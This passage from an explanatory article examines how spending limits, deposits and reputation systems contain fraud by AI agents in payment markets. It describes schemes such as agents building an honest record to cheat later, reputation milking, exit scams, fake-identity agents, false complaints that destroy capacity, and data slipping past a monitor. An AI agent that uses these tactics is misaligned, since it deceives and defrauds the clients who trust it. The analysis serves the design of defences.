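Zhang and colleagues built a test network from payments that owners of ERC-8004 agents made to each other on Ethereum from January to August 2026. It has 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12. They counted every past payment as a job that satisfied the client, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

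With as many as 10,000 fake agents added, the amount at risk stayed at the original limit. Two comparison rules, which based the spending limit on the number or the value of good reports, allowed 10,000 times as much. Those rules had no overall cap, so the gap follows from the design. The result shows that the software enforces the proven bound, but it doesn't measure how much fraud AgentValve would prevent in a real market.

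The researchers tested 100 payments, each no larger than the median capacity, between owners connected by some chain. The system admitted 50 per cent of them when it could use up to eight routes of ten links each, and 13 per cent when it could use only a single route of two links. For 44 per cent of the requests, the network didn't have enough capacity on any combination of routes. Payments between randomly chosen owners would be admitted far less often, because only 1.8 per cent of all pairs have any connection.

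Zhang and colleagues expect refusals to become rarer as the market grows. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, two routes of up to ten links were enough to admit 99 per cent of requests. But the artificial network spreads its links evenly, while the real one depends on a few. Removing the most important link from the real network disconnected 11.8 per cent of the connected pairs, and removing 50 links disconnected about half.

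An attacker can try to remove such links with false complaints. It buys a service through other agents' links and then gives a bad verdict, which destroys capacity along the route. To get a route into the honest part of the network, it must first pay an honest agent and approve the job. If routes can have at most h links, each dollar paid to honest agents in this way can destroy up to h − 1 dollars of capacity between them. A limit of six links would allow up to $5 of damage per dollar, and the damage reached the maximum in a network built as the worst case. The attacker's cost could be lower because the calculation ignores refunds and the value of the services it bought.

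Admitting a payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. That is trivial for a $400 advance, but most agents' payments are much smaller. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million x402 payments and found a median of $0.01. The check would cost about 4 to 21 times that amount, although a cheaper blockchain would reduce this.

### Building a record in order to cheat

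AgentValve limits the loss from a fraud but doesn't remove the motive for one. Reputation milking and whitewashing are old problems in online commerce. According to *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013), Kerr and Cohen studied both, as well as the exit, in which a seller commits a last fraud before leaving the market. Milking works if every rating counts equally, regardless of the sale price. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) builds the same tactics into a simulated market of language-model agents.

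Evolution, an online black market, shows how sudden an exit can be. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), it was the largest platform of its kind and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. Its administrators then took it offline and kept the money in its users' accounts, and traders took two to three days to begin to realise what was happening. Sellers who moved to another platform, including honest ones, had to open new accounts without their old ratings.

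*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when such a fraud pays. Each agent has a reputation score and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Together they determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent each period. An honest agent earns a fee f on every unit of volume. A dishonest one takes a larger share θ once, pays a cost to start again, and continues with a damaged or empty record. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, since income one period later is worth β times as much to it.

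A better reputation gives the agent more future business to lose, but it also gives it more money to steal. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers. In the simplest case, one job barely changes a reputation and the agent has posted no deposit. Honest work is then worth f per unit of volume in every period, or f / (1 − β) in total. Temptation grows with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − β).

With θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, taken from the paper's numerical examples, an agent with β = 0.90 values its future fees at 0.60 per unit of volume. That is less than the 0.70 it can steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. At β = 0.95, the future fees are worth 1.20, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

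Their formula for this case also gives the volume at which the agent switches. In the table, volume runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that starts again has a volume of 0.01.

| Discount factor β | Cost of starting again | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | Volume above 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0 | Always |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Never |
| 0.95 | 0 | Volume below 0.27 |

In the first row, a spending limit that keeps the agent's volume below 0.45 also keeps it honest. In the last row, a limit that keeps volume below 0.27 could make the agent less honest, because it would earn too little from honest work to care about its reputation. A firm that can't tell how patient an agent is therefore can't assume that a low limit will improve its conduct, although the limit still reduces how much the agent can take.

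A deposit can also help. In the first row, it is enough for the agent to risk forfeiting 10 per cent of the volume it handles, if tying up the money costs 3 per cent per period. But Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents put less effort into their work as the required deposit rises, because the cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable.

They also compare letting an agent keep its identity and part of its record after a fraud with forcing it to start again under a new identity. The forced restart deters fraud more, because the agent loses everything that made its reputation valuable. The greater danger in their model is a record that survives misconduct, as MolTrust's permanent minimum scores would. A new identity still weakens deterrence if it costs little and the agent can quickly rebuild its business.

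The model has one agent, no fake ratings and no chance events, and it assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's position. An agent that expects to escape notice would have more reason to cheat. Gatta and colleagues chose the parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from market data, so the model shows that reputation can increase the temptation to cheat but not how often it does.

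### Limits that rise with trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes more general limits. Under its "graduated authority," low-trust agents face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. The framework gives no amounts, and each delegator applies its own private threshold. The import firm might let a translator with a good public record handle a $50 brochure alone, have an employee approve a $400 advance, and refuse access to the shipping records.

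Gatta and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because graduated authority removes caps and oversight as an agent's reputation rises, and an impatient agent may gain most from cheating at that point. The framework also proposes circuit breakers, which cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops, but these can only prevent frauds after the first.

AgentValve's limits also rise with good work. Before their first job together, the firm could pay the translator up to $300. If the firm approves a $250 job, the new direct link raises the limit to $550, and the $400 advance that the system refused earlier can go through. A patient cheat can use this to build up its limit. But the limit grows with the value of approved jobs, not their number, so a hundred $4 menus add $400, whereas a hundred good ratings might help the translator win a job of any size. The translator must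 therefore do paid work in proportion to what it later wants to steal, though this isn't necessarily a sacrifice, since it also earns money from the honest jobs.

Ramji and colleagues use a similar network to recommend sellers. Their ratings start from the sellers a buyer already pays, so an attacker has to spend real money with those sellers to gain influence. In simulated attacks, manipulating the best of these ratings cost 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard method that counts customers in common. But the security argument holds only if the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. An agent that does honest work for a buyer in order to cheat later would be such a seller.

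The way a limit counts payments matters as much as its size. If graduated authority caps each payment at $50, a dishonest agent can collect $400 in eight payments. If it caps each agent at $50 in total, an owner with 100 agents can collect $5,000. AgentValve prevents both while the payments await a verdict, because the reservations add up across payments and identities. It doesn't limit the total over a longer period, so a firm whose agents make thousands of one-cent payments would also need a daily or monthly budget.

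### Newcomers and losses without a price

AgentValve lets newcomers in, but entry is not cheap. A translator that pays a $50 fee gets $50 of capacity from a trust root and can do one $50 job for the firm. If the firm then relies only on its direct link to the translator, it can pay for further jobs of $50, $100 and $200, each after the previous one succeeds. After these four jobs, the link has $400 of capacity, which is enough to support the advance. An honest translator with low margins may find the fee hard to earn back, and a rich attacker can buy more capacity. Still, under the bound's assumptions, an attacker who pays $400 for capacity and steals $400 gains nothing.

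The shipping records are a harder case, because capacity measures only payments. The firm could pay the translator $50, well within its limit, and lose $10,000 if the records leak. The firm could treat access to the records as a $10,000 payment and require that much free capacity, but in a network like the one in the tests, where the median link supports about $12, hardly any agent would qualify. The firm might also discover the leak only months later, after it had approved the job and so increased the translator's capacity.

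Limiting the amount of data doesn't solve this either, because even the few bytes that got past AEGIS could contain a password. For sensitive access, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends permissions that cover only the data a task needs, expire when the task ends and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. The purchasing agent could use a spending limit for the advance and decide separately, under stricter rules, whether the translator may read the records.
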